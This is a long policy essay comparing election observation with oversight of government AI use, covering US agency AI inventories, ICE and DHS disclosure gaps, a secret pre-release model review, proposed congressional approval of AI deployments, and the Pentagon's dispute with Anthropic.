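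Internet voting offers a way to share that control. OSCE/ODIHR describes systems in which each member of an electoral board holds part of the key that decrypts the votes. The key to an agency's log could be split among a court, the government's members of a committee and the opposition's members, with any two of the three parts enough to open it. The government's members could not then open the log alone or block an inspection that the other two wanted.

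Even so, an opposition party is a weaker check here than in an election. A losing candidate always cares about the count, but an opposition that expects to govern soon may want to inherit a surveillance system intact, and the people most exposed to it may be foreigners or minorities whom no party is keen to defend. Opposition members who see classified records also cannot publish them, as Venezuela's opposition did with its tally sheets. A log may have millions of entries, though other AI systems could help search it.

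### Secret votes and public counts

Elections combine a secret ballot with a public count, so secrecy alone does not rule out outside checks. Checking the total does not require knowing who cast which vote. Under OSCE commitments, voters must not be able to prove how they voted, because someone could then bribe or threaten them. The Federal Constitutional Court still rejected ballot secrecy as a reason for sharply limiting public checks on the result.

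An agency could similarly keep its targets and methods secret but publish the number of searches, their legal grounds and how many lacked approval. It would have to group small figures together, as election officials may have to when very few people vote in one place.

The comparison fails in one important respect, because a total of 430 searches looks the same whether the targets were bank robbers or opposition candidates. Someone outside the agency therefore has to see the names, and that person will normally need a security clearance. A published hash would at least let them confirm that the log is the one the agency kept at the time.

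The outside body would also need to know which systems should be sending it logs. Before Venezuela's election, the council gave the parties a list of all 30,026 polling stations with the number of registered voters at each. Without that list, the Carter Center could not have worked out how many votes were missing.

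## US government AI inventories: monitoring from self-reported lists

US federal agencies' AI use-case inventories are the closest equivalent a monitor of state AI has to Venezuela's list of polling stations. The agencies compile these inventories every year and publish a version of them. Each agency decides which of the systems it uses belong on the list, describes them and rates how much harm they could do, with no outside observer taking part.

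### What agencies have to list

President Trump ordered the first inventories in 2020, and Congress made them a legal duty two years later. *Agency Inventories and Artificial Intelligence Use Cases* (2022), a section of the U.S. Code, requires agencies to list their current and planned uses of AI and to publish the lists as far as is practicable and lawful. The duty expires after five years, in early 2028, unless Congress renews it. The section sets no penalty for leaving a use out.

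The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) writes the detailed rules. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies report AI by use rather than by product, so a model that does two jobs should appear twice. They must list uses they are developing, testing or running, and those they have recently stopped, whether they built the software or bought it. Agencies can declare 20 routine uses collectively, such as scheduling meetings, drafting documents and unlocking phones by face.

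The inventories exclude many of the areas where state AI power is greatest. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies submit no inventory. Other agencies leave out most research, as well as AI that is part of a national security system, a legal category that includes computer systems for intelligence, military command and weapons. Agencies also decide for themselves which of the remaining entries to keep off the public list. They may withhold an entry if the Freedom of Information Act would let them withhold the information, but not to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment.

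A monitor would want to know how often officials use a system, on how many people, and under what legal authority, but OMB's form has no fields for this information. Even a complete entry for a facial recognition tool could therefore describe one used for ten searches or for ten million.

### The "high-impact" label

The most important field is the one for risk. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the memo that governs civilian use of AI, calls a use high-impact when the system's output is "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. It presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including facial recognition and social media monitoring by police, risk assessments of asylum seekers, and screening of job applicants. An agency can rebut the presumption in writing.

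Before using a system labelled high-impact, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects, and someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review that assessment. The agency must also monitor the system, train its operators and, where appropriate, let people appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the system. Small, short pilots are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements. That officer also keeps the inventory and is responsible for promoting AI within the agency. The Declaration of Principles would probably bar someone with a similar conflict of interest from an election observation mission.

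It is very hard for outsiders to tell how much an official relied on a system's output. An officer who glances at a face match before making an arrest can always say the match was only one factor. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI rules, told FedScoop, a news site on government technology, that it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision at all. Her test would cover more systems, including some that hardly matter, whereas the memo's stated aim is to keep safeguards in proportion to risk. But the narrower test gives agencies a lot of discretion over which systems to count. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), the government's personnel office advised in August that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the category.

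### What the 2025 lists contained

OMB's combined list for 2025, published on 14 April 2026, contains 3,611 uses. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) put the increase at 105%, from 1,757 in 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) put it at 69%, which implies about 2,100 uses in 2024. It is therefore unclear how many uses agencies reported that year.

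A longer list does not necessarily mean that an agency uses more AI. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that NASA went from 18 entries to 425, though the agency said its use had not changed much. NASA had started to include research projects that it previously left out. The other agencies together still added about 1,000 entries, and some of that growth probably reflects greater use of AI.

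Agencies labelled 445 uses, or 12%, as high-impact. They decided that another 110 were not high-impact, although OMB's rules presume that they are. Brookings found that the entries for more than 85% of the high-impact systems in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. A reader of the list cannot tell whether the safeguards were missing or just unreported.

Brookings also found that offices applied the high-impact label inconsistently. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) removed it whenever a system's output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection, which is in the same department, kept it on systems whose output was not the sole basis for a decision. Some offices listed the same tool with different risk ratings. The inconsistency looks more like confusion than concealment, but it means nobody can compare agencies by counting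 their high-impact systems.

### Homeland Security's revisions

Both agencies belong to the Department of Homeland Security, whose list has probably attracted the most scrutiny. The list had about 240 entries, judging by Brookings' figures. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted 205 active uses in January. The department labelled 51 of them (25%) as high-impact and 108 as not. The other 46 (22%) were presumed high-impact, but the department decided they were not. One of the 46 was ELITE, a tool from the data company Palantir that helps deportation officers find people. The department said ELITE was not high-impact because it only produces addresses.

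Another entry was for Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents in the field check faces and fingerprints against government records. The department labelled the app high-impact. Agents had used it since May 2025, yet in January ICE still had not finished the impact assessment, and people whom the app misidentified had no way to appeal. The news site 404 Media had revealed the app to the public before the inventory listed it.

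The department posted a revised list in July, more than three months after the deadline for safeguards. It had filled in most of the missing fields, but some of the other changes were odd, as FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes:

- Customs and Border Protection dropped the high-impact label from an identity app for travellers, gave no reason, and deleted the safeguard information it had previously published.
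- ICE moved a licence-plate tracking tool back to "pilot", which can exempt it from the safeguards, although the tool had been in operation since September 2025. It deleted the safeguard fields, all of which had previously read "in-progress".
- ICE disclosed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been running since June 2025. In January it had listed the tool as not yet in use.
- ICE retired Hurricane Score, which had rated since 2019 how likely people were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending.

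Under OMB's memo, agencies must publish a justification whenever they decide that a presumed high-impact system is not high-impact, so the unexplained change to the travellers' app appears to break the rules. In *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argued in October that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's own minimal standards.

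Outsiders noticed the deletions because they could compare the July list with January's. As with Venezuela's tally sheets, it mattered that other people already had the earlier record. The comparison would be easier if each AI use kept a permanent number. Agencies assign such numbers for OMB, but the guidance lets them leave the numbers out of the public version.

### The records that came out in court

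The best evidence of what the lists omit comes from internal Homeland Security records, which three immigrant-rights and legal groups obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* (Mackler, 2026) reports that ICE had about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the department's public inventory listed 23.

The difference of 19 is large, but the two lists may not have counted the same things. The inventory counts uses, and uses and tools may not correspond one to one. The internal list may also have included tools that ICE had stopped using or had not yet started to use. Customs and Border Protection's records listed roughly 75 systems, of which 13 were inactive. ICE may also have had a lawful reason to withhold some of the 19. Mackler writes that agencies disclose "only a small fraction" of their AI tools, but 23 out of 42 is more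 than half.

The gap seems to have closed at Customs and Border Protection. The internal records showed 62 active systems, and the agency's public page now lists about 60. That is encouraging, but the two counts come from different times and may not cover the same systems.

The lawsuit also showed that the immigration service had extended an asylum screening tool to the whole country before anyone approved the privacy assessment that the law requires. A count could not have shown this. The tool flags applications for extra scrutiny, but applicants do not learn that it has flagged them, so they do not know to complain.

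### The Pentagon's 378 uses

The Pentagon does not have to publish an AI inventory, so outsiders depend on auditors even for a total count. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had already found incomplete data in the early civilian inventories. It has a legal right to agencies' records and does not need an invitation.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, gives the Pentagon's total as 378 AI uses in February. That is fewer than NASA listed, probably because the two count uses differently. The figure comes from Pentagon officials, so it is self-reported, like the civilian lists.

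A Senate committee had asked GAO to review how the Pentagon carries out and oversees its own guidance on responsible AI. The auditors looked at the rules, spoke to the officials in charge, and examined selected uses from parts of the department, including automatic target recognition and AI agents. They could assess the Pentagon's internal checks this way, but they could not determine whether 378 was the full number, because a review of selected uses cannot reveal the ones that nobody reported.

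The Pentagon's internal checks were weak. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office overseeing responsible AI had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts in February. In August 2025 the department moved its chief AI officer down a level, from reporting to the deputy secretary to reporting to the head of research and engineering. GAO recommended that the Pentagon address its staffing needs and define roles in the forum where its components discuss these problems. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on AI. GAO can investigate the department without an invitation, but like ODIHR it cannot enforce its recommendations.

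### Why sampling works for polling stations

Election observers can check a national result without visiting most polling stations. In a parallel vote count, they draw a random sample of stations from the official list, send someone to record the count at each one, and estimate the national result from those counts.

Suppose a country has 20,000 stations of about equal size and observers cover 1,000. A candidate's share of the vote varies from station to station, with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the average) of 20 percentage points. The margin of error, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is then

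1.96 × (20 ÷ √1,000) × √(1 − 1,000 ÷ 20,000) ≈ 1.2 points.

The last factor is a small correction for having sampled 5% of the stations. If the candidate averages 54% in the sample and the authorities announce 47%, either the announced result or the observers' data is wrong. The observers have no direct data on the other 19,000 stations, but they can generalise to them because every station had the same one-in-20 chance of selection.

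An inspector who samples from an inventory cannot select an AI system that is missing from it. Suppose an inspector had examined all 23 tools that ICE listed in 2024 and found every one lawful. If ICE actually had 42 comparable tools, the lawful share could be anywhere from 55% (23 of 42) to 100%. If nobody knows how many tools exist, the lower limit could be almost anything. A bigger sample would not help, since the inspector has already checked the whole list.

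### Why a second incomplete list does not solve the problem

Statisticians have a method for estimating the size of a population that nobody has fully counted. Biologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, then make a second catch and count how many of those fish have marks. If few do, the lake must hold many more. The usual formula multiplies the sizes of the two catches and divides by the number of fish that appear in both.

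A capture-recapture estimate would treat ICE's internal and public lists as independent samples of its AI tools, which they may not be. If 18 of the 23 public tools also appeared among the 42 internal ones, the estimated total would be 42 × 23 ÷ 18, or about 54 tools. The two lists together would name 47, leaving about seven on neither.

But suppose all 23 public tools are among the 42, as one would expect if officials wrote the public list by shortening the internal one. The estimate is then 42 × 23 ÷ 23 = 42, however many tools ICE kept off both lists. If the true number were 60, with 18 tools known only to a small unit, the formula would still give 42, and the internal list would wrongly appear complete.

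The method assumes that being on one list does not affect a tool's chance of being on the other. This is roughly true of fish but not of a government's lists, because an official who wants to hide a tool will try to keep it off both. The two lists are also subject to the same legal exemptions. OMB's current guidance lets an agency withhold from its public inventory whatever the Freedom of Information Act exempts, and the plaintiffs got the internal records under the same act, so the most sensitive tools are likely to be missing from both lists.

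A better second list would come from a source that omits systems for different reasons. Purchasing records are one possibility, because contractors have to be paid, and Brookings found that they were involved in developing 72% of the operational systems for which agencies reported the developer. Security approvals are another, because federal systems normally need one before they go into use. Neither source would catch everything, since an agency can build a tool itself or add a new use to software it already has. But comparing them with the inventory would give the monitor the names of missing systems to ask about, which is more useful than an estimate of how many there are.

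### What the inventories achieve

Despite these gaps, the inventories are useful to the public. *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) used the list to question plans to hand sensitive government functions to AI. Because agencies must include planned uses, critics can sometimes object before a system goes live, though the warning can come too late, as it did with ICE's translation tool. People can also check a public list against other records. The 42 tools in the court records revealed what ICE had chosen to disclose only because they could be compared with the 23 it had published.

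The inventories have survived two changes of president, which suggests some support in both parties. The risk labels and safeguards are less secure because they depend on an OMB memo, which replaced an earlier one and could itself be replaced.

### Checking the lists and punishing omissions

Outside verification would probably help most. Mackler calls for independent audits, and agencies' inspectors general already do some of these. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that an inspector general told the Small Business Administration in September to classify its high-impact uses better. Inspectors general work inside the executive branch and the president can dismiss them, so GAO would be a safer choice for the most contentious agencies.

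Auditors could check a random sample of the inventory's entries rather than all of them. Suppose 22 of the 445 high-impact entries, about 5%, contained false statements about safeguards. If auditors investigated 60 entries at random, they would have only about a 4% chance of missing all 22. Such audits would deter agencies from lying in the inventory. To find systems missing from the inventory, auditors would need to search contracts and security approvals separately.

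Penalties need care, because a fine for incomplete high-impact entries would add to the incentive current rules already give agencies to disclose less. An official who labels a system high-impact has to document a long list of safeguards. Dropping the label removes most of that work, and leaving the system off the list avoids all of it. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, told FedScoop that "the file gets thinner" once Homeland Security decides a system is lower risk.

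Leaving a system off the inventory should therefore carry the heaviest penalty. Congress could forbid agencies to pay for or run an AI system that has no inventory number. Payment officials would then have a reason to ask for the number, and a missing entry would cause trouble for the agency immediately instead of years later in court. Mackler's similar proposal, which would need no new law, is to suspend any system that lacks a completed and published privacy assessment.

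### A classified annex

Monitoring based on these inventories would miss the systems that matter most unless the military and the intelligence agencies also had to keep lists. They could put these lists in a classified annex to the inventory. Members of the congressional oversight committees, who may see classified information because of their office, could read it, as could committee staff with security clearances.

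One precedent is the Biden White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which set rules for high-impact uses of AI in national security. The agencies it covered had to keep an inventory of those uses, as FedScoop reported. In June 2026 Trump replaced the memorandum behind the framework and rescinded the associated guidance. EPIC, a privacy group, objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum contained no comparable framework.

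The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered officials to write a policy for AI in national security systems within 90 days, including reporting requirements, and to keep it as close to the civilian rules as is "appropriate". The civilian rules require an inventory, so the policy could bring back a secret one. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, but for sensitive security issues in general, not specifically for a list of systems. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025) requires intelligence agencies to track how well their AI performs and whether it is lawful, which would be hard to do without some record of the systems they have.

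Agencies could still publish the number of systems in the annex and, as with a search log, a hash of the full list. OMB already requires civilian agencies to publish a similar total for withheld systems for which they have waived a safeguard. But agencies would be reporting on themselves, and people outside government could not sue to test the annex as they did with ICE's list. The annex's readers would need the right, and enough technical staff, to check it against contracts, security approvals and the systems themselves.

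## The secret US review of new AI models: no fixed date and no public report

Agencies update their AI inventories once a year, but AI companies release new models every few weeks. Since June 2026 the US government has been setting up a process to examine some of these models before release. The government is the observer in this process and private companies give it access, which reverses the roles in election observation. One of the agencies in charge, the National Security Agency (NSA), is also an intelligence service that could use a model that is good at hacking.

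### What the order provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to design the review, with a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

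They also had to design a voluntary framework for the companies. A developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who get it next. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the government may see a model well over a month before the public does. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing.

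The order calls for "appropriate" limits on use and disclosure, but it does not specify whether the NSA may use a model in its own operations during that time, which a monitor of state AI would want to know. The test is also too narrow to cover a model that is poor at hacking but excellent at picking out a government's critics from phone records.

On 3 August an official said the framework was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. The order classifies the benchmarking process but neither requires nor forbids publishing the framework. Some companies outside the meetings might not volunteer for the review because they know too little about it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework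 close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

The government had already cut back on what it published. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests new models and used to publish its findings. About a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried the order out. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays that report and adds that CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally.

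### How voluntary the review is

Officials intervened in releases before the framework existed. In June the government effectively took two Anthropic models off the market by placing them under export controls, as Forlini (2026) describes in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. It then worked with the company on security before letting the models return. The shutdown lasted 19 days, according to De Mooy (2026) in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only.

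That is a fair description of the pressure on companies, though the order gives officials no new legal power to compel them. A government that can remove a product from sale has far more leverage over the people it observes than an election mission, which can only threaten to stay away. Nobody outside the government can check how it uses that leverage.

### What has happened since August

The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, and Conner (2026, *The Many Open Questions*) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered or who had seen it. The Chinese business news outlet Yicai reported that five Democratic senators had written to the White House before the August meeting to request the criteria (高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*).

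On 29 September Trump and the heads of six AI companies agreed an accord that includes independent safety evaluations, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*. Trump also created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to settle how the government should handle the technology. The director of national intelligence chairs it, and a defence undersecretary is to build a system for companies to report hacks and other incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Both officials work in parts of government that a monitor of state AI would most want to inspect.

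*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the task force has since given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. It also describes three bills in Congress that would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The most demanding, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The government would learn much more about the companies from these steps, but the public would still learn little about what agencies do with the models.

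### What the government could publish

The White House declined to comment to Axios on the secrecy, and Forlini found it unclear whether officials were protecting national security or avoiding outside advice. There are good reasons for some secrecy, but they don't explain why the government has to hide how long a review takes or what the possible outcomes are. A published hacking test could show foreign intelligence services what American officials know how to detect, and developers could train their models to pass it. Companies would also hesitate to hand over unreleased models if their designs might leak.

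De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that some technical detail should stay classified. She points to export controls, where for decades the government has published thresholds, such as encryption key length or chip performance, while keeping its assessment methods secret. Companies could therefore work out whether the rules applied to them.

The comparison is weaker for the threshold than for the rest of the process. A company knows the key length of its own encryption product, but nobody knows how well a model can hack until someone tests it. An earlier federal rule set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations of training computation. De Mooy notes that this number becomes less informative as methods grow more efficient, and that cheap further training can make a model more capable without crossing the threshold. She would use any such number only to decide which models need a closer look.

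Her case for disclosing facts about the process is stronger. She wants annual figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and how each one ended, plus prompt notice of any restriction and the reason for it. Each review would end in one of five ways: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of fixed length, or a restriction under a named law. If a review wasn't finished in time, the company could release the model.

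The outcome of a review can reveal something about its secret findings. If officials restrict a model, foreign spies will guess that it is good at hacking. But silence would not have hidden the June shutdown, because customers notice when a product disappears. The dates of a review might reveal a company's release plans, but officials could avoid this by publishing the dates after the release.

A monitor inspecting secret government systems could divide its reporting in the same way. It could publish the date of each inspection, how long the agency made it wait, what kinds of records the agency withheld, and whether it referred anything to a court. The public could then tell whether the monitor was able to do its job. Only cleared readers would see the targets and methods. ODIHR already reports on its access as well as on elections.

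### No polling day

Even with better reporting, a monitor would not know when to look. Election observers can plan around polling day, but a government AI system has no such date. Its abilities change when the supplier replaces or updates the model, the agency connects a new data source, or someone gives the system a new permission, such as sending orders without an official's approval. Normally only the model changes are announced, and they are frequent. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) that Google's 18 November release was its fourth model in seven weeks.

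ODIHR published its final report on Hungary 232 days after the vote. At Google's autumn pace, one company would release about 19 models in that time, and about five in the two months that the OSCE handbook treats as normal for such a report. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because ODIHR published its main conclusions within a day of the vote and an agency need not adopt every new model. But a final report on an election is still useful years later, because the next election will work in much the same way, while one on an AI system could easily describe a system the agency has already replaced.

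Tying reviews to public releases would not fix this. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that the most advanced systems are first used inside the companies that build them. They expect that some will never be released. A government could also gain a new capability without a public release, by developing its own model or using a company's unreleased one. US agencies are also under pressure to move quickly. In June the White House set deadlines for deploying AI across the military and the intelligence agencies, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

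De Mooy raises a related problem with reviewing models one at a time. Much of what AI systems can do now depends on which models work together and what data and tools they can reach. Two models that are harmless on their own might form a dangerous system if one can search tax files and the other can freeze bank accounts.

### Asking Congress first

The law could require public events where AI systems do not produce them. The most developed proposal is O'Keefe's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (2026). The US Senate must confirm the heads of government departments. O'Keefe argues that if a few AI systems come to do nearly all of a department's work, their design will matter at least as much as who runs the department.

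Under this proposal, Congress would first list the government functions most open to abuse, such as criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and the use of troops at home. It would then ban AI from those functions unless a specific law allowed it. To get an exception, the president would send Congress a description of the system, its safeguards and test results, who could use it and for what, and which later changes would be allowed. Before voting, Congress could amend the terms, add an expiry date and require regular reports. Officials who knowingly broke the ban and suppliers who knowingly helped them could face criminal penalties.

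The vote would give outsiders a date to prepare for, as an election does. Opposition parties, journalists and civil liberties groups could object before the system went into use. Unlike an inventory, the resulting list of approved systems would have legal force, so an agency that ran an unlisted system in one of these areas would generally be breaking the law.

However, O'Keefe would make an exception for testing, approving it in advance because agencies need to build something before they can ask permission to use it. ICE has already shown how an agency might exploit this, by moving a licence-plate tool that was in operation back to "pilot". O'Keefe would also exempt some narrow AI systems, meaning those built for one kind of task, because they are unlikely to replace enough officials to be destabilising. That could exempt face recognition, which can do a lot of harm without replacing any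 officials.

O'Keefe concedes that Congress is gridlocked and lacks technical expertise, and proposes a new research office with separate staff for each party, some of whom would be cleared to study classified systems. The office would help the minority party ask good questions, but it would not give that party the votes to stop a president whose party controls both chambers. A gridlocked Congress could also block useful systems, which would tempt agencies to label more of their work as testing.

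### What slips between events

O'Keefe gives the example of a system that combines purchased data, camera footage, intelligence and government files, looks for possible crimes, obtains warrants and decides whether to recommend prosecution. Suppose Congress approves a version for two years that needs an officer's consent for each warrant, and the law requires the agency to report major changes. The table lists four things that might happen afterwards and whether each would come to light.

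| What happens | Review before a model's release | Duty to report changes | Expiry after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 3: the supplier installs a more capable model | Only its hacking ability, if it is covered | Yes, if the agency reports it | Yes, 21 months later |
| Month 5: the agency adds tax records | No | Yes, if the agency reports it | Yes, 19 months later |
| Month 8: the system starts seeking warrants without an officer's consent | No | Yes, if the agency reports it | Yes, 16 months later |
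| Month 10: an official tells it to start with opposition donors | No | No, because the system has not changed | Only if records survive and someone reads them |

A duty to report changes works quickly, but it depends on the agency and on how the law defines a major change. Congress will receive thousands of notices about minor repairs if the definition is too broad, and officials will decide for themselves what counts if it is too vague, as they do with the "high-impact" label. A better law would name the changes that must be reported: a new model, a new category of data, a new group of users, or a new power to act without human consent.

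The hash check that specialists use on voting machines could reduce reliance on the agency's word. An agency could file a hash of its approved model, data connections and permissions with an outside body. If the system then calculated a fresh hash every day, any change would show up even if nobody reported it. The outside body would need independent access to the system to confirm that the hash matched what was running. That access is harder to get on a military network, where even the supplier may not see what happens after delivery.

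An expiry date forces legislators to decide whether to renew a power, but they can act only on what they know by then. The Patriot Act of 2001 included a surveillance power with an expiry date. Congress renewed the power several times while the NSA was secretly relying on it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, exposed the programme in 2013. His leak allowed reformers to use the next renewal deadline, in 2015, to get Congress to end the bulk collection.

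The official who targets opposition donors is the hardest to catch, because the abuse requires no new model, data or permission. Inspectors would have to look at how people use the system, and occasional visits are a poor way to do that. Suppose the abuse lasts 30 days, starting at a random time, and a monitor makes two evenly spaced visits a year, each lasting a week. The chance that a visit overlaps with the abuse is

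2 × (30 + 7) ÷ 365 ≈ 20%.

To be sure that a visit overlapped with a review, the monitor would have to leave no more than 30 days between visits. Nuclear inspectors use similar reasoning to decide how often to visit. But an official who knew the visit dates in advance could wait until the inspectors had gone.

If the system keeps a tamper-evident log of every instruction, with a copy outside the agency, a monitor could find the abuse on a single visit a year later. But by then the donors might already have faced searches or charges. For systems that can do serious harm within days, the monitor would need software that reads the log as it grows and alerts someone outside the chain of command to suspicious patterns, such as a sudden run of searches on one party's donors. The software would produce false alarms, and a careful official could evade it by spreading the searches out or mixing them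 with ordinary ones. So the monitor would also need the right to open individual cases and ask why the system chose those people.

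## Commercial AI on military networks: the supplier as a witness

A monitor of state AI would want the company that supplies an army's AI as an informant, because the company understands the model better than the army does, works outside the chain of command, and might notice abuse that occasional inspections miss. But a long dispute between the US military and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, suggests that a supplier may see very little and may suffer serious consequences for objecting.

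### From contract to blacklist

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms of use allowed the Pentagon to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. They banned its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons can kill without a person deciding to. These bans were in force when the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

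In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* argues that current models are too unreliable for such weapons and that such surveillance violates fundamental rights. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that legislators had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind. If he is right, "lawful" is a weak limit, since a use can be lawful simply because nobody has legislated on it.

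On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Amodei three days to accept. If Amodei did not, Hegseth threatened either to label Anthropic a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats treated the company as both a danger to national security and an essential supplier.

Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. On the morning of 4 March, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The formal designations, under two different laws, reached Anthropic later that day.

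A supply chain risk is, roughly, the danger that someone will tamper with technology the government buys. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), when Congress passed the newer of the two laws in 2018, it had in mind companies such as Kaspersky, a Russian software firm with alleged links to Russian intelligence. Anthropic knew of no earlier case in which the government had used this power.

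### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic had to sue in two courts, because only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review designations under the 2018 law. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down the designation under the older law. That law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin held that Congress meant the law to cover covert acts, whereas Anthropic had argued openly about a contract.

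Lin also found that officials had punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. She doubted that they really feared sabotage. Michael was still trying to close a deal after calling the company an unacceptable threat, and by April the government was discussing how to use Anthropic's new model, Mythos. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Lin blocked the wider bans that Trump and Hegseth had announced. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all dealings with Anthropic.

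On 25 September the other court, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result. Its decision in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), No. 26-1049, upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one. That law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the law does not require a bad motive. He wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

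The majority accepted that Anthropic might be unable to switch Claude off remotely. But the company shapes each new version through training, and the Pentagon cannot keep using an old version indefinitely, so the Pentagon would remain exposed to Anthropic's choices. The majority also found that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of its views on AI regulation. It held that any failure to give advance notice did no harm, since Anthropic had made its case to the Pentagon afterwards and lost.

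Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because "manipulate" follows words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" in the 2018 law, she read it as covering only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own terms. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat. The majority's reading could apply broadly, because leading AI developers generally train their models to refuse some requests, and each refusal denies a function to somebody.

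The rulings are compatible on the definition of a supply chain risk, because the two laws use different words. They conflict on why the Pentagon acted, which matters more to potential informants. The September ruling left the designation in force, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree to, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

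### What the supplier could see

In the memo justifying the designations, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The lawsuits therefore produced unusually detailed evidence about what a supplier can see and do once its model is running on a military network. The table sets out that evidence and its gaps.

| | What the court papers establish | What remains unclear |
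|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. Software gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores. | Whether anyone in government reviews the scores |
| Data retention | Anthropic has no direct view of how the Pentagon uses the model. | Whether the Pentagon or its cloud providers keep the prompts, and for how long |
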